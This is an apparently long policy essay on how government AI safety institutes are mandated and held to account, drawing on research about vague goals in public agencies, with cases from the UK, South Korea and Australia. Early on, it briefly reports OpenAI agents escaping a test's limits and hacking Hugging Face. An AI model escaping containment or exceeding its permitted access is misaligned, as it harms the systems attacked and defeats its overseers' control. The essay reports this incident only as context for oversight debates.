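# Goal ambiguity and accountability in government AI safety institutes

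## What AI safety institutes and AI ministries are, and what it means to hold them to account

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, researches their risks or writes guidance about them, usually without any power to regulate the companies that make them. Britain founded the first in November 2023, and roughly ten other governments have followed. Some governments, including Britain's and Canada's, have also made AI a minister's main job. This work costs public money, and eventually a parliamentary committee, an auditor or a finance ministry looking for savings has to decide whether it is working.

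A committee that wants to know whether the British institute has succeeded will start from the institute's mandate, the official text that sets out what it is meant to do. That text is *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper in which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" when AI improves quickly and unexpectedly. The department did not define surprise, specify whose surprise counts, or explain how to measure a reduction in it.

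Suppose the committee applies that sentence to the summer of 2026. In July, several OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The chair of the House of Commons science committee raised the case in a letter to Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). One member could call the episode a surprise, and so a failure. Another could reply that the government had fair warning, because the institute's test results, published in May, showed that the length of cyber task leading models reliably complete had been doubling every five months since late 2024. Narayan reported this finding to Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026). Both members would be reading the mission correctly. Scholars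 of public administration call this evaluative ambiguity, and they distinguish it from vagueness about what a mission means, what action it requires and which goal comes first.

This question is being discussed in Westminster. In October, Taylor asked in the magazine *The House* whether the UK's AI Security Institute was still fit for purpose (Taylor, 2026, *The UK's AI Security Institute*).

### What an institute does

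The department gave the UK institute three functions: testing advanced AI systems, doing and encouraging basic research on AI safety, and sharing information among governments, companies, academics and the public. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 article on the AI policy site of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, lists the same three as the core functions that institutes elsewhere share. Officials usually call the tests "evaluations", but that word also means systematic judgements of how well a public body has done its work, so "model testing" is a clearer name for tests of AI systems.

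In November 2024, Ilott and Leung, then the institute's director and chief technology officer, described its testing in *Our First Year*. Automated benchmarks put hundreds of questions to a model to assess its abilities quickly. In red-teaming, experts on a particular threat probe the model through detailed scenarios. In human uplift studies, which work much like randomised trials, novices or computer science students attempt a potentially harmful task, and researchers measure whether having the model helps them. The institute examines cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse, how well models act on their own, the strength of safeguards and effects on society. It does not publish every result, since many contain sensitive material, so outsiders have to judge the institute without seeing all of its work, good or bad.

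The AI Security Institute, as the UK body has called itself since 2025, also has more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers and gives away its testing software, Inspect. The American institute focused more on standards from the start, and its job was to bring organisations together to develop common ways of testing. Advice to ministers is mostly private, though some becomes public. For example, the AI Security Institute (2026) sent a letter to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November, and his office published it the next day. The institute is also working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how the state should respond to incidents involving AI agents, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

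### How it differs from a regulator and from an AI ministry

A regulator can require companies to act. The European Union's AI Office, for example, can request information from providers of AI models and apply sanctions to enforce the AI Act, the EU's law on AI. It also contains a safety unit that does much the same work as an institute, so one body can have both roles.

The department wrote in 2023 that Britain's institute "is not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe and would hold no responsibility for decisions to release one. Ilott and Leung repeated a year later that its tests are not "government safety certificates". The institute depends on companies choosing to let it test their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) stress in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to compel anyone. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade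 Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the British approach, including the lack of statutory powers for model access and the lack of a "power to stop".

This affects what a committee can fairly blame the institute for. If a company releases a harmful model, that was the company's decision. Blame is harder to assign when tests are missing, because the company may have refused access or the institute may have negotiated badly for it, and an outsider often cannot tell which.

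An AI ministry is a minister, with or without a department, whose title or instructions make AI a main responsibility. Ministers settle policy, take bills to Parliament and answer there for the results. Narayan, who now attends cabinet, has a wide brief. In a speech of 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) took credit for banning the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent and for announcing a social media ban for under-16s, and promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Safety institutes have no power to do any of these things. Narayan described the institute as a body of over a hundred technical experts who work out how AI systems behave.

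The founding paper makes the same distinction. The department kept the tasks of finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening the country's AI capabilities, so a committee worried about slow uptake of AI in hospitals should question the minister. The distinction is less clear in places, because the department also expected the institute to enable wider adoption by making AI safer.

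The government's website lists the AI Security Institute as part of the Cabinet Office, but the institute's own site still places it in the science department. In July 2026, the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) introduced a Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, chaired by Lord Vallance. This taskforce is separate from the 2023 one that the institute grew out of.

### How the institutes arose and spread

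The model dates from a few months in 2023. Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in Downing Street. Sunak recalled in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of development "was surprising even to them". The institute's mission later also referred to surprise.

The government had by then announced a Frontier AI Taskforce, and the leading companies had pledged to give it priority access to their systems. In November, at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, Sunak announced that the taskforce would become a permanent institute, which kept the voluntary access the companies had pledged. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* quotes Gina Raimondo, the US Secretary of Commerce, promising that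 the British body would work "in lockstep" with an American one. The US institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and standards, which helps explain its leaning.

Japan, Singapore and Canada followed within months. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union announced a network, which first met in San Francisco that November. Some members, including Australia, had no dedicated body when they joined. Australia had an institute by 2026, and *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security*, by Ayres and Charlton, announced that it would cooperate more closely with the British one. Other governments gave the work to an existing organisation, so counts of institutes differ. Singapore, for example, used its Digital Trust Centre, according to *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*,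 by Kore and Dhawan.

Both original institutes changed their names in 2025. Kyle (2025), then the science secretary, told the Commons science committee that the British body's new name, "AI Security Institute", better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications. The American body became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI.

Ilott and Leung admitted that there had been "no playbook" for an AI safety institute, which partly explains the mandate. Ministers were writing instructions for a kind of organisation nobody had run before, and the leading AI companies were telling them that the companies could not see far ahead either.

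### What accountability means

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, such as an institute or a minister, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a committee, an auditor or a court, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This is narrower than the everyday sense of "accountable", which is often general praise for officials who are open or well-behaved, and an observer can check for it.

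Transparency, control and participation all fail this test. Publishing test reports on a website is transparency, which helps a forum but does not create one. A prime minister who moves an institute from one department to another is exercising control, and can have full control without anyone having to explain anything. Consulting people before a decision is participation, whereas accountability concerns past conduct.

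Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the last element, possible consequences, and some would say that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens argued that without possible consequences an account is only information given without commitment, though the forum need never use its power. Bovens preferred "consequences" to "sanctions", partly because an ombudsman often gets wrongs put right without any formal power to punish, and partly because forums can reward as well as blame. Consequences can also be indirect. For example, an audit office exposes waste, parliament presses the minister, and the minister presses the agency. A British select committee, which can neither cut the institute's budget nor dismiss its director, usually works this way.

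The science committee's two-page letter to Narayan, dated 4 September 2026, has most of these elements. The chair, Chi Onwurah, asked specific questions about the Hugging Face incident and asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient. She set a deadline of 18 September and said that both the letter and the reply would be published. Narayan's statement to the House on 7 September addressed related issues, but it was a written statement, so members could not question the minister on the spot.

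### Evaluation without accountability, and the reverse

An evaluation is a judgement of performance, and anyone with evidence can make one. In November 2026, for example, Cavanaugh and Camilleri called the UK institute "highly effective". They cited the dozens of vulnerabilities it had found in models before release, the adoption of its tools by safety non-profits and its success in recruiting technical staff on lower pay than the private sector offers. This was a brief evaluation, but it did not hold the institute to account, because they were writing in a personal capacity on a policy website and the institute did not have to answer them.

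Parliament, meanwhile, had some difficulty getting an answer from the institute. Byrne (2026), who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, complained to the institute's director on 7 September in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that a meeting requested in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the date finally offered fell in a recess. He demanded a reply by 15 September and copied in the minister. *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) reports that the institute appeared before the committee on 13 October, alongside senior officials. The committee had given the institute a forum and a rebuke, with the minister's knowledge, but it had not judged the institute's performance. Its inquiries were about other subjects. It had first wanted the meeting for an inquiry into AI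 and the workforce, and the October session opened one on AI adoption, safety and governance. The ten gaps in its November report concern the law and the duties of companies.

### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

Evaluators sort their evidence into inputs, outputs and outcomes. Inputs are the resources a body uses. The UK institute lists £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing power. Outputs are what a body produces, such as test reports, software and advice. The UK institute tested 16 models in its first year, and Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, put the total at over 30 by October 2025. Outcomes are changes in the world that the body causes, such as a company repairing a weakness before release, a minister dropping a bad policy or an attack being prevented.

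Outputs are easy to count but are a poor measure of performance by themselves. The number of models tested, for example, can rise just because companies release more models. The public is paying for outcomes, but other people produce most of them, and some consist of the absence of an event. Kore and Dhawan suggest judging institutes by their influence on policy, public trust and industry practice, their scientific contributions, and how well they coordinate across borders. Of these, an institute largely controls only its scientific contributions.

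"Minimise surprise" describes an outcome. The figures for staff, money and models tested measure inputs and outputs, and the department did not connect them to that outcome in the founding paper.

### Where a vague mandate could do damage

Bovens's definition lets the forum pass judgement but doesn't specify the standard it should use. The political scientist Johan Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, says that accountability also involves formulating and applying standards for assessing conduct. A vague mandate affects this part of accountability most. If the mandate sets no standard, each forum applies its own, perhaps chosen after the event, and the institute cannot know beforehand what will count as success.

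A loose mission weakens the explanation less directly. It lets an institute choose which of its activities to report, and the institute will naturally choose those that went well. Ilott and Leung's anniversary account covers models tested, tools released and agreements signed, but not whether anyone in government is surprised less often. The duty to appear and answer questions, however, does not depend on how a mission is worded. Byrne's complaint rested on what Parliament expects of any public body. A persistent committee could also ask the director what the institute meant by "surprise" and how it would know if there were less of it.

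The department did attach a consequence in 2023, when it promised the institute its 2024–25 level of funding every year for the rest of the decade, subject to the institute "demonstrating the continued requirement" for the money. That is a test of need, which a failing institute could pass, since a nasty surprise from AI would probably strengthen the case for more funds. Ministers also remain free to rename, move or shrink an institute whether or not anyone has judged its work. The institute then faces consequences, but its staff cannot tell which part of their conduct, if any, caused them.

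## What research on public agencies says vague goals do

Vague missions are common in government, and scholars had theories about why long before anyone measured the effects. The political scientist Theodore Lowi argued in *The End of Liberalism* (1979) that a bill often needs loose wording to win a majority. Legislators who disagree about what an agency should do can still vote for the same text if each can read it their own way, which leaves the agency to deal with the disagreement afterwards.

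In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson wrote that even an agency with a clear main task must also meet what he called contextual goals, such as protecting privacy or following procurement rules. Officials don't always want clearer instructions, since vague ones leave them with more power.

Lawmakers also run short of time and knowledge. Pandey and Wright (2006), in *Connecting the Dots in Public Management*, cite figures showing that the US Congress doubled its hours in session between the 1950s and the 1980s and that its committees more than doubled theirs. The workload still exceeded the time available, so Congress left many decisions to agencies. When nobody understands a problem well, a legislature cannot specify in advance what an agency should do about it.

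Lowi's explanation fits the UK institute badly, because the department simply published the founding paper and ministers did not have to build a parliamentary majority around it. Lack of knowledge is a better explanation, since neither the ministers nor the companies advising them could see far ahead. Clear wording also has drawbacks. *Goals, Ambiguity, and Performance in U.S. Federal Programs and Agencies* (Jung, 2009) recounts Regan's study of personal information policy in the United States and Britain, which found that more explicit goals threatened the turf of more organisations, caused more conflict and narrowed the range of possible change.

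### Four kinds of ambiguity and how researchers measured them

Much of the early evidence came from case studies and from surveys asking managers whether their organisation's goals were clear. *Consequences of goal ambiguity in public organizations* (Chun and Rainey, 2006) reports that public and private managers rated the clarity of their goals about equally, although experts on public management had repeatedly said that government goals were vaguer. Either the experts were wrong or managers' opinions are a poor measure of goal clarity. A manager with twenty years at an agency may find its mission clear and still disagree with a colleague about what it means.

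Chun and Rainey (2005), in *Goal Ambiguity in US Federal Agencies*, used documents to score 115 federal agencies on four kinds of goal ambiguity. They treated a goal as ambiguous to the extent that it leaves room for interpretation.

**Mission comprehension ambiguity** is how much room for interpretation a mission leaves when people try to understand and explain it. Chun and Rainey scored it with the Gunning Fog index, a readability formula that adds the average number of words per sentence to the percentage of words with three or more syllables, then multiplies the total by 0.4. The result is roughly the years of schooling a reader needs. But a sentence can be easy to read and still be vague. "Keep people safe" scores 1.2, or about one year of schooling, yet it gives an agency almost no guidance.

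**Directive ambiguity** is the room for interpretation an agency has when it turns its mission into instructions for specific actions. Chun and Rainey measured it by dividing the number of pages of rules an agency had issued by the number of pages of law it administered, reasoning that a vague law forces an agency to write more rules. Kenneth Meier had devised the same ratio in 1980 to measure the power of agencies, so a high score could mean a vague law, a powerful agency or a lot of technical detail. *The Political Environment of Public Organizations* (Lee, 2006), which reused Chun and Rainey's data, reports a correlation of only 0.29 between this ratio and another measure of directive ambiguity, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration had a ratio of 62, against an average of about 5, and Lee left it out of the analysis of this measure.

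**Evaluative ambiguity** is how much room for interpretation there is in judging an agency's progress towards its mission. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 required federal agencies to publish performance plans and reports, with the aim of focusing them on results. Chun and Rainey calculated the share of each agency's performance indicators that were subjective or merely counted work done. A workplace regulator that tracked inspections instead of injuries, for example, would score higher. The average share was 55%, ranging from 6% to 94% across agencies, so despite the law, agencies often reported how much work they did instead of what it achieved.

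This is the best-checked of the four measures. When a second person independently coded a sample of the agencies, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.91. Among 24 agencies that Congress's audit office graded for clarity, those with higher ambiguity scores tended to have worse grades (a correlation of 0.52).

**Priority ambiguity** is how much room an agency's goals leave for deciding which comes first. Chun and Rainey counted each agency's long-term goals and annual targets, put the two counts on a common scale and averaged them. The measure doesn't include ranking, so an agency with twenty ranked goals would score as vaguer than one with three unranked goals.

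### Which agencies have the vaguest goals

Chun and Rainey found no link between the readability of a mission and any of the agency traits they tested. Agencies funded mainly by government, rather than by fees or sales, had more of the other three kinds of goal ambiguity. Agencies working on complex problems had more directive and evaluative ambiguity. Agencies whose programmes drew testimony from many interest groups tended to have more goals. Older agencies also had more goals but less directive ambiguity, perhaps because lawmakers had learned over time what to ask for. Agency size made no difference.

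Lee examined the old claim that politics makes goals vague. Lee scored the attention each agency received from Congress, the president and the news media, and compared the scores with how ambiguous its goals were, controlling for size, age, funding and other traits. The results are standardised coefficients, so 0.39 means that an agency one standard deviation (the usual unit of spread) higher in attention tended to be 0.39 standard deviations higher in ambiguity.

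Attention from Congress had a coefficient of 0.25 for evaluative ambiguity and 0.39 for priority ambiguity. The coefficients for presidential attention were 0.31 and 0.37, and those for media attention were 0.25 and 0.19. Lee found no reliable link between the three kinds of attention combined and directive ambiguity. So agencies that received more attention from politicians tended to have more goals and fewer objective indicators of results.

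This could happen because politicians add tasks to the agencies they notice, or because agencies with many tasks attract notice, and data from a single period cannot separate the two. Lee found a pattern that fits the first explanation. The link between congressional attention and the number of goals was weaker in agencies whose heads served fixed terms, that were run by a board, or that had to balance the parties among their leaders, all of which make it harder for politicians to steer an agency. However, none of these arrangements reliably weakened the link with presidential attention.

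Agencies can reduce vagueness themselves. Those with a larger share of management and programme analysts on their staff had somewhat less evaluative ambiguity (−0.18 in the model that combined all three kinds of attention).

### Vague goals and performance

Chun and Rainey (2005), in *Goal ambiguity and organizational performance in US Federal agencies*, compared the ambiguity scores with federal employees' opinions of their own agencies, taken from a 2000 survey for the National Partnership for Reinventing Government, the Clinton administration's reform programme. For an earlier round, the Partnership (1998) sent questionnaires to 34,401 employees in 48 organisations, and 40% replied.

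Chun and Rainey took four indicators of performance from the survey. The table shows how each one differed in agencies with more ambiguous goals, after controlling for many other traits.

| More of this kind of ambiguity | Managerial effectiveness | Customer service orientation | Productivity | Work quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission (harder-to-read mission statement) | Better | Better | No clear link | No clear link |
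| Directive (more rules per page of law) | Worse | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Evaluative (fewer objective indicators of results) | Worse | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Priority (more goals) | Worse | No clear link | No clear link | No clear link |

The directive and evaluative rows support the theory that vague goals harm performance. The mission row contradicts it, since agencies with harder-to-read mission statements got better ratings from their staff. I think this more likely reflects a flaw in the Fog index than a benefit of vague missions, because an agency full of specialists may use long words and also be well run. Jung later dropped the mission measure, and *Organizational goal ambiguity and job satisfaction in the public sector* measured mission ambiguity with a 2005 survey of federal employees instead of the Fog index.

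Jung also wanted better evidence of performance than staff opinions. In 2003 the White House Office of Management and Budget created the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART) to score federal programmes on their design, planning, management and results. Jung used PART to study 767 programmes, taking the measures of ambiguity from the 2006 data and the performance scores from 2007.

The expected mechanism came from psychology, where goal-setting experiments have repeatedly found that people perform better with a specific, difficult goal that they accept than when told to do their best. Jung illustrates the difference by contrasting a goal of cutting traffic accidents by 10% with a goal of simply cutting them.

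Jung measured whether a programme's goals had specific targets, whether they had specific time frames, and what share of them concerned outputs instead of outcomes. For 97 agencies, Jung also calculated how far their programmes had actually reached their targets. These are the standardised coefficients:

| Kind of vagueness | Planning score (767 programmes) | Results score (767 programmes) | Overall rating (767 programmes) | Targets achieved (97 agencies) |
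|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unspecific targets | −0.22 | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| Unspecific time frames | −0.01 (not significant) | −0.05 (not significant) | −0.08 | −0.19 (weak evidence) |
| Outputs instead of outcomes | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.19 |

Every coefficient is negative, and vague targets have the strongest link with performance. If overall ratings followed a bell curve, a coefficient of −0.30 would mean that a programme with targets one standard deviation vaguer than average would be expected to rank around the 38th percentile. That is a noticeable difference, but many vague programmes would still do better than clear ones. In the analysis of agencies, the coefficient was 0.21 for good management and −0.26 for having more programmes, so goal clarity was one of several influences of similar strength.

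Jung wrote that clearer goals are not a cure-all and warned that some programmes should not specify their goals too early. *Extending the Theory of Goal Ambiguity to Programs* (Jung, 2014) again found that programmes with more ambiguous goals tended to have lower PART scores, after accounting for possible biases.

*The Effects of Program Type and Goal Ambiguity On Performance* (Thomas and Jung, 2012) reports preliminary results in which some dimensions of ambiguity affected PART scores for some types of programme and not for others. PART sorted programmes into seven types, including regulation, block grants, and research and development. The averages in Jung's table therefore may not hold for a research programme.

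### Vague goals and the people who work under them

Vague goals might lower performance by leaving staff unsure what to do. Pandey and Wright tested part of this idea with a national survey of managers in state human service agencies. They found that some kinds of political influence were associated with vaguer organisational goals, and that vaguer goals were associated with more role ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about what one's job requires. The link between vague goals and role ambiguity was partly direct and partly through the organisation's structure, which they expected to become more bureaucratic when goals were vague.

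Models of political control often treat an official who fails to carry out politicians' wishes as a shirker. Pandey and Wright suggest that the official may instead have received conflicting signals from several political masters. A committee that questions a hesitant director could easily mistake the effects of conflicting signals for shirking.

Other studies of staff had similar results. In *The Effects of Goal Ambiguity on Bureaucratic Culture in Public Organizations*, Chun used data on 25,814 officials and found that directive, evaluative and priority ambiguity were all associated with more perceived red tape. Directive and priority ambiguity were also associated with a stronger sense that the organisation was centralised. In *Organizational goal characteristics and public duty motivation in U.S. federal agencies*, Jung and Rainey (2011) found that employees of agencies with vaguer goals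 were less likely to say that their duty as public employees motivated them to do a good job. They measured this motivation with a single survey question.

The finding on red tape fits an older argument by Lyden, summarised by Jung, that governments tend to control the means of a policy when its ends are unclear and accountability is important. Overseers who cannot tell whether an agency is succeeding can still check that it followed the hiring rules and filled in the right forms. Such checks could be a burden for a research institute that has to recruit quickly and change its tests every few months.

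*Navigating Ambiguity in Crisis* (2025) compares South Korean survey answers from 2019 and 2020, with 6,552 respondents in all. It reports that the link between vague goals and poor performance grew stronger after the Covid-19 pandemic began. A safety institute might face something similar after a serious AI incident, when everyone needs to know who is responsible for what. But the pandemic changed so much else in government that I would not put much weight on this comparison.

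In *A Conceptual Framework for Analysis of Goal Ambiguity in Public Organizations*, Rainey and Jung (2015) gathered the field's claims into a set of linked propositions about the causes of goal ambiguity and its good and bad effects. They describe research that supports some of these propositions, but the rest are hypotheses, so a government drafting a mandate should not read the framework as a list of proven effects.

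### How far to trust these findings

The survey evidence is limited by its reliance on opinions. Chun and Rainey rejected managers' opinions as a measure of goal clarity but used employees' opinions to measure performance. Using separate sources does help, because an employee's mood could not affect both scores. Still, staff may rate their agency highly because they like their colleagues, and they often cannot see its effects on the public. Pandey and Wright's survey asked state managers about both their goals and their roles, so their mood could have affected both answers. Moynihan and Pandey (2005) used the same survey to study the performance of state health and human services agencies, and their results also depend on what officials said.

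PART scores came from outside the agencies, but using them to measure the effects of vague goals is partly circular. As Lee notes, programmes were scored in part on whether they had a limited number of specific, ambitious long-term goals that focused on outcomes. A programme with vague goals therefore lost marks whatever it achieved. This affects the results score less, although a programme without targets would have had trouble proving its results.

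Jung considered a related objection, that PART favours programmes whose goals are easy to state, and replied that specific targets also make failure easier to detect. I find this only partly convincing. It explains why a clear programme might score badly on results, but vague programmes still lost marks automatically. The measure of targets achieved avoids most of the problem, since it compares what programmes did with what they had promised, but an agency can do well on it by promising little.

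The studies also cannot establish what causes what. Good managers may both write clear goals and run good programmes, in which case clearer wording would do little for a badly managed agency. Jung found that better-managed programmes had more specific targets. But the link between vagueness and targets achieved remained after Jung controlled for management capacity, so management probably does not explain all of it. Randomly assigning clearer goals to some agencies would settle the question, but a government is unlikely to agree to that.

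A small group of connected researchers produced most of this evidence. Rainey worked with Chun and supervised Jung's and Lee's dissertations, and Lee reused the dataset Chun and Rainey had built. Most of their data describe American federal agencies between the late 1990s and 2007. Those agencies answer to a president and a separately elected Congress, which is one reason to expect conflicting instructions. A British institute answers to ministers who normally command a majority in Parliament, so it should face fewer contradictory orders at any one time, although a new minister can still change its aims.

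These studies measured performance, motivation, red tape and confusion about roles, but not accountability. They did not examine whether committees asked worse questions of agencies with vague goals, whether auditors reached weaker conclusions about them, or whether their leaders escaped consequences more often.

### What carries over to a small, young research body

An AI safety institute would be an outlier in this research. The 115 federal agencies in Lee's data were 75 years old on average and the youngest was seven, while the UK institute is three years old. The smallest agency had about 200 full-time employees, while the institute lists a little over 100 technical staff. Most of the agencies administered laws or ran programmes for the public, whereas the institute mainly tests models and does research.

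The concepts can apply to any goal, but the original measures are harder to apply to an institute. Chun and Rainey measured directive ambiguity as a ratio of rules to law, which can't be calculated for a body that issues no rules and administers no statute. Their findings on directive ambiguity are therefore of little use for understanding an institute, and its mandate needs a different method of scoring.

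The research also suggests that the institute's goals are likely to be somewhat vague. Federal agencies that relied on government money or worked on poorly understood problems tended to have vaguer goals, and the institute does both. Lee found the same for agencies with a larger share of professional staff, and the institute employs many specialists. Agencies that received more political attention also tended to have vaguer goals, and the institute has received plenty since the Bletchley Park summit. Comparing it with a passport office would therefore be unfair, and an evaluator should not blame all of the vagueness on careless drafting.

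I am most confident in applying the finding on evaluative ambiguity to AI safety institutes. It showed up in employees' opinions, PART scores and the rate at which agencies reached their targets, and the reason for it does not depend on American politics. An organisation that counts only its own activity, such as models tested, will be slow to notice when that activity achieves nothing. The findings on research programmes are too mixed to show how large this risk is for an institute. Jung's warning about specifying goals too early probably applies more to a new science than to a road safety programme.

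It is harder to infer from this research that vague goals also weaken accountability. One purpose of the performance plans that Chun and Rainey scored was to let Congress judge the agencies, and an agency that scored 94% gave Congress almost nothing except subjective indicators and counts of its own work. This plausibly made Congress's job harder. But a determined committee can demand better evidence than an agency volunteers, and an agency with excellent indicators may face a committee that never reads them. Blaming a vague mandate for weak oversight of an institute therefore requires examining the oversight itself, including what the committee asked, what evidence it received, and whether it could reach a judgement.

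## Finding the document that sets the mandate

The studies of American agencies drew on laws, performance plans and annual targets. Anyone judging an AI safety institute may find only a minister's speech, a web page and a budget figure, and these may conflict. They have to decide which text sets the mandate before asking how vague it is.

It makes sense to start with the texts that are hardest to change, such as a law, which binds the institute and its minister until a parliament votes to alter it. A web page isn't binding, but it may be the only place where the government has written down the institute's goals.

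### Where to look, in order

Statutes are the best place to start. Only a legislature can change one, usually over several months and in public, so a minister cannot quietly alter a mandate set by statute. Statutes can still change quickly, however. South Korea's AI Basic Act, a general law on AI that the National Assembly passed in December 2024, took effect on 22 January 2026. The official English text from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) lists two amending acts before that date, the second from 20 January, so a 2025 translation is out of date.

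The next place to look is an executive order or decree, which a president or cabinet can issue without a vote and revoke just as easily. Joe Biden signed an order on AI days before his administration announced the US institute, and Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Governments normally publish orders and decrees, so the public learns of a change but may have no say in it. South Korea's process is slower. The science ministry released a first draft of the AI Basic Act's enforcement decree in September 2025 and opened a mandatory 40-day public preview in November (Seungmin Helen Lee, 2026, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*). According to Digital Policy Alert, the draft covers how the ministry designates and runs the safety institute. The ministry can therefore settle much about the institute without going back to the National Assembly.

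A framework agreement between a department and an arm's-length public body sets out who appoints the body's head, what the body must report and who approves its spending. The two sides can rewrite it in weeks. In Britain the Treasury normally has to agree, and departments publish the text and put a copy in Parliament's libraries. An institute that is part of a department is unlikely to have a framework agreement, because a department cannot make an agreement with itself. For an institute hosted by a university, the nearest equivalent is a grant agreement, which the parties may keep private.

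A budget line gives an amount, a period and a purpose, perhaps in ten words. Parliaments vote on budgets every year, usually as large totals, so a minister can often move money between smaller items without a new vote, and members find out later from the accounts. The period can be more useful than the amount. In 2024 Canada funded its institute for five years, so somebody has to decide whether to continue before the money runs out. Where no law or agreement sets a review date, the end of the funding period is the closest substitute.

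Strategies come next. A cabinet or committee can replace one at any time, and usually announces the new one for publicity. 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the action plan of South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee, covers 2026 to 2028 and has twelve strategic fields, from computing infrastructure to defence, none of which has "safety" in its name. A strategy like this helps an evaluator see where safety ranks among a government's aims, but it is a poor source for the institute's own goals.

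An evaluator should consult speeches, press releases and web pages last. A press office can rewrite a web page quickly and without notice, so the evaluator should save a dated copy.

An institute's mandate is the highest text in this order that gives it a purpose. Lower texts can add detail but cannot overrule it. However, the highest text often contains very little about goals, and most of the detail is in documents that a ministry can change on its own.

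### South Korea

The institute opened on 27 November 2024, a month before the Assembly passed the Act. The science ministry appointed Kim Myung-joo, a professor of information security, as the institute's first director that month, for a term that ends on 11 November 2027 (The Asia Business Daily, *Professor Kim Myung-joo of Seoul Women's University Appointed as the First Director*). At the opening, Kim told reporters that the institute would be "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency". Kim also promised that Korean AI companies would meet no obstacles abroad (The Asia Business Daily, *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*).

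Article 12 of the Act now covers the institute. In Seungmin Lee's summary, the Act called for the science minister to "establish, designate, or operate" a body that researches and analyses AI safety risks and works on cooperation. This gives the minister considerable choice over the institute's legal form. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Policy* web page lists more duties, including a consulting service, responses to national security risks, assessments of AI's impact and an information system. A reader who starts there could easily assume that the law requires all of these, and would have to check each one against Article 12 and the decree.

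Korean sources often call the body the "AI Safety Research Institute", but Articles 22-2 and 22-3, which were added to the Act later, deal with other AI research institutes, so someone searching the Act for "research institute" may find the wrong provisions.

### Australia

The Australian institute's press release came before its mandate, as shown in *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a set of internal papers that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources released under freedom of information law. On 20 and 21 November 2025, officials sent the minister's office a draft media release and talking points, at the office's request. The government announced the institute on 25 November. The plan that officials gave ministers that week still listed defining the institute's scope, objectives and performance indicators, and designing a way to evaluate it, as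 work to be done.

Journalists covering the launch had only the announcement to work from. Citing the governing Labor party, the magazine Information Age reported that the institute would ensure AI companies complied with Australian laws. In February 2026 officials told the assistant minister that the institute "is not a compliance or enforcement body" and has no statutory powers. An evaluator who relied on the launch coverage to identify the mandate could mark the institute down for not enforcing the law.

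Neither text has much authority, since one is a news report of a political announcement and the other is internal advice that a minister was free to reject. The February paper is later and more specific, and the officials setting up the institute wrote it. The decisive reason to believe it is that a government body needs a law before it can force companies to do anything, and Australia has not passed one for the institute.

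A second conflict, which is harder to spot, concerns the institute's first goal. In the internal February paper, that goal is to "enable government to understand emerging developments in AI". On the website of Australia's AI Safety Institute, it is to "analyse and test new AI models and applications". If the institute tested ten models well and nobody in government read the results, it would meet the website's goal but not the internal paper's. The institute also has a more demanding role towards other agencies in the internal paper, where it is expected to track whether they act on AI risks and to help ensure that no risk is overlooked. On the website, its role is only to "support" them.

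I would judge the institute against the internal version, because it is closer to what the public would care about. But the institute's managers could fairly object that they never published it as a promise.

Published figures for the budget also differ slightly. A release from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources gives A$29.9 million, the February paper gives A$29.8 million over four years, and ADM+S, an Australian research centre, gives A$29.4 million. An evaluator should quote the figure given to parliament. The Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR* lists A$29.8 million over four years, then A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. The later funding has no end date, so unlike Canada's five-year grant, it sets no deadline for reconsidering the institute.

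### The other five

Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, announced an AI safety institute in December 2023, and it opened two months later inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. Japan has since passed an AI law, but the table of contents in Japanese Law Translation's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律* (2025) lists chapters on a national AI plan and a strategy headquarters and none on the institute. However, the economy minister sets the agency's goals for several years at a time and evaluates it every year, so readers can look for the institute in those evaluations.

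Canada's institute, which is part of the industry department, also began with a prime minister's announcement. Justin Trudeau announced it in April 2024, shortly before the federal budget that funded it. In Singapore, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University took on the role, so the institute's goals may be in the centre's funding terms and not in any law.

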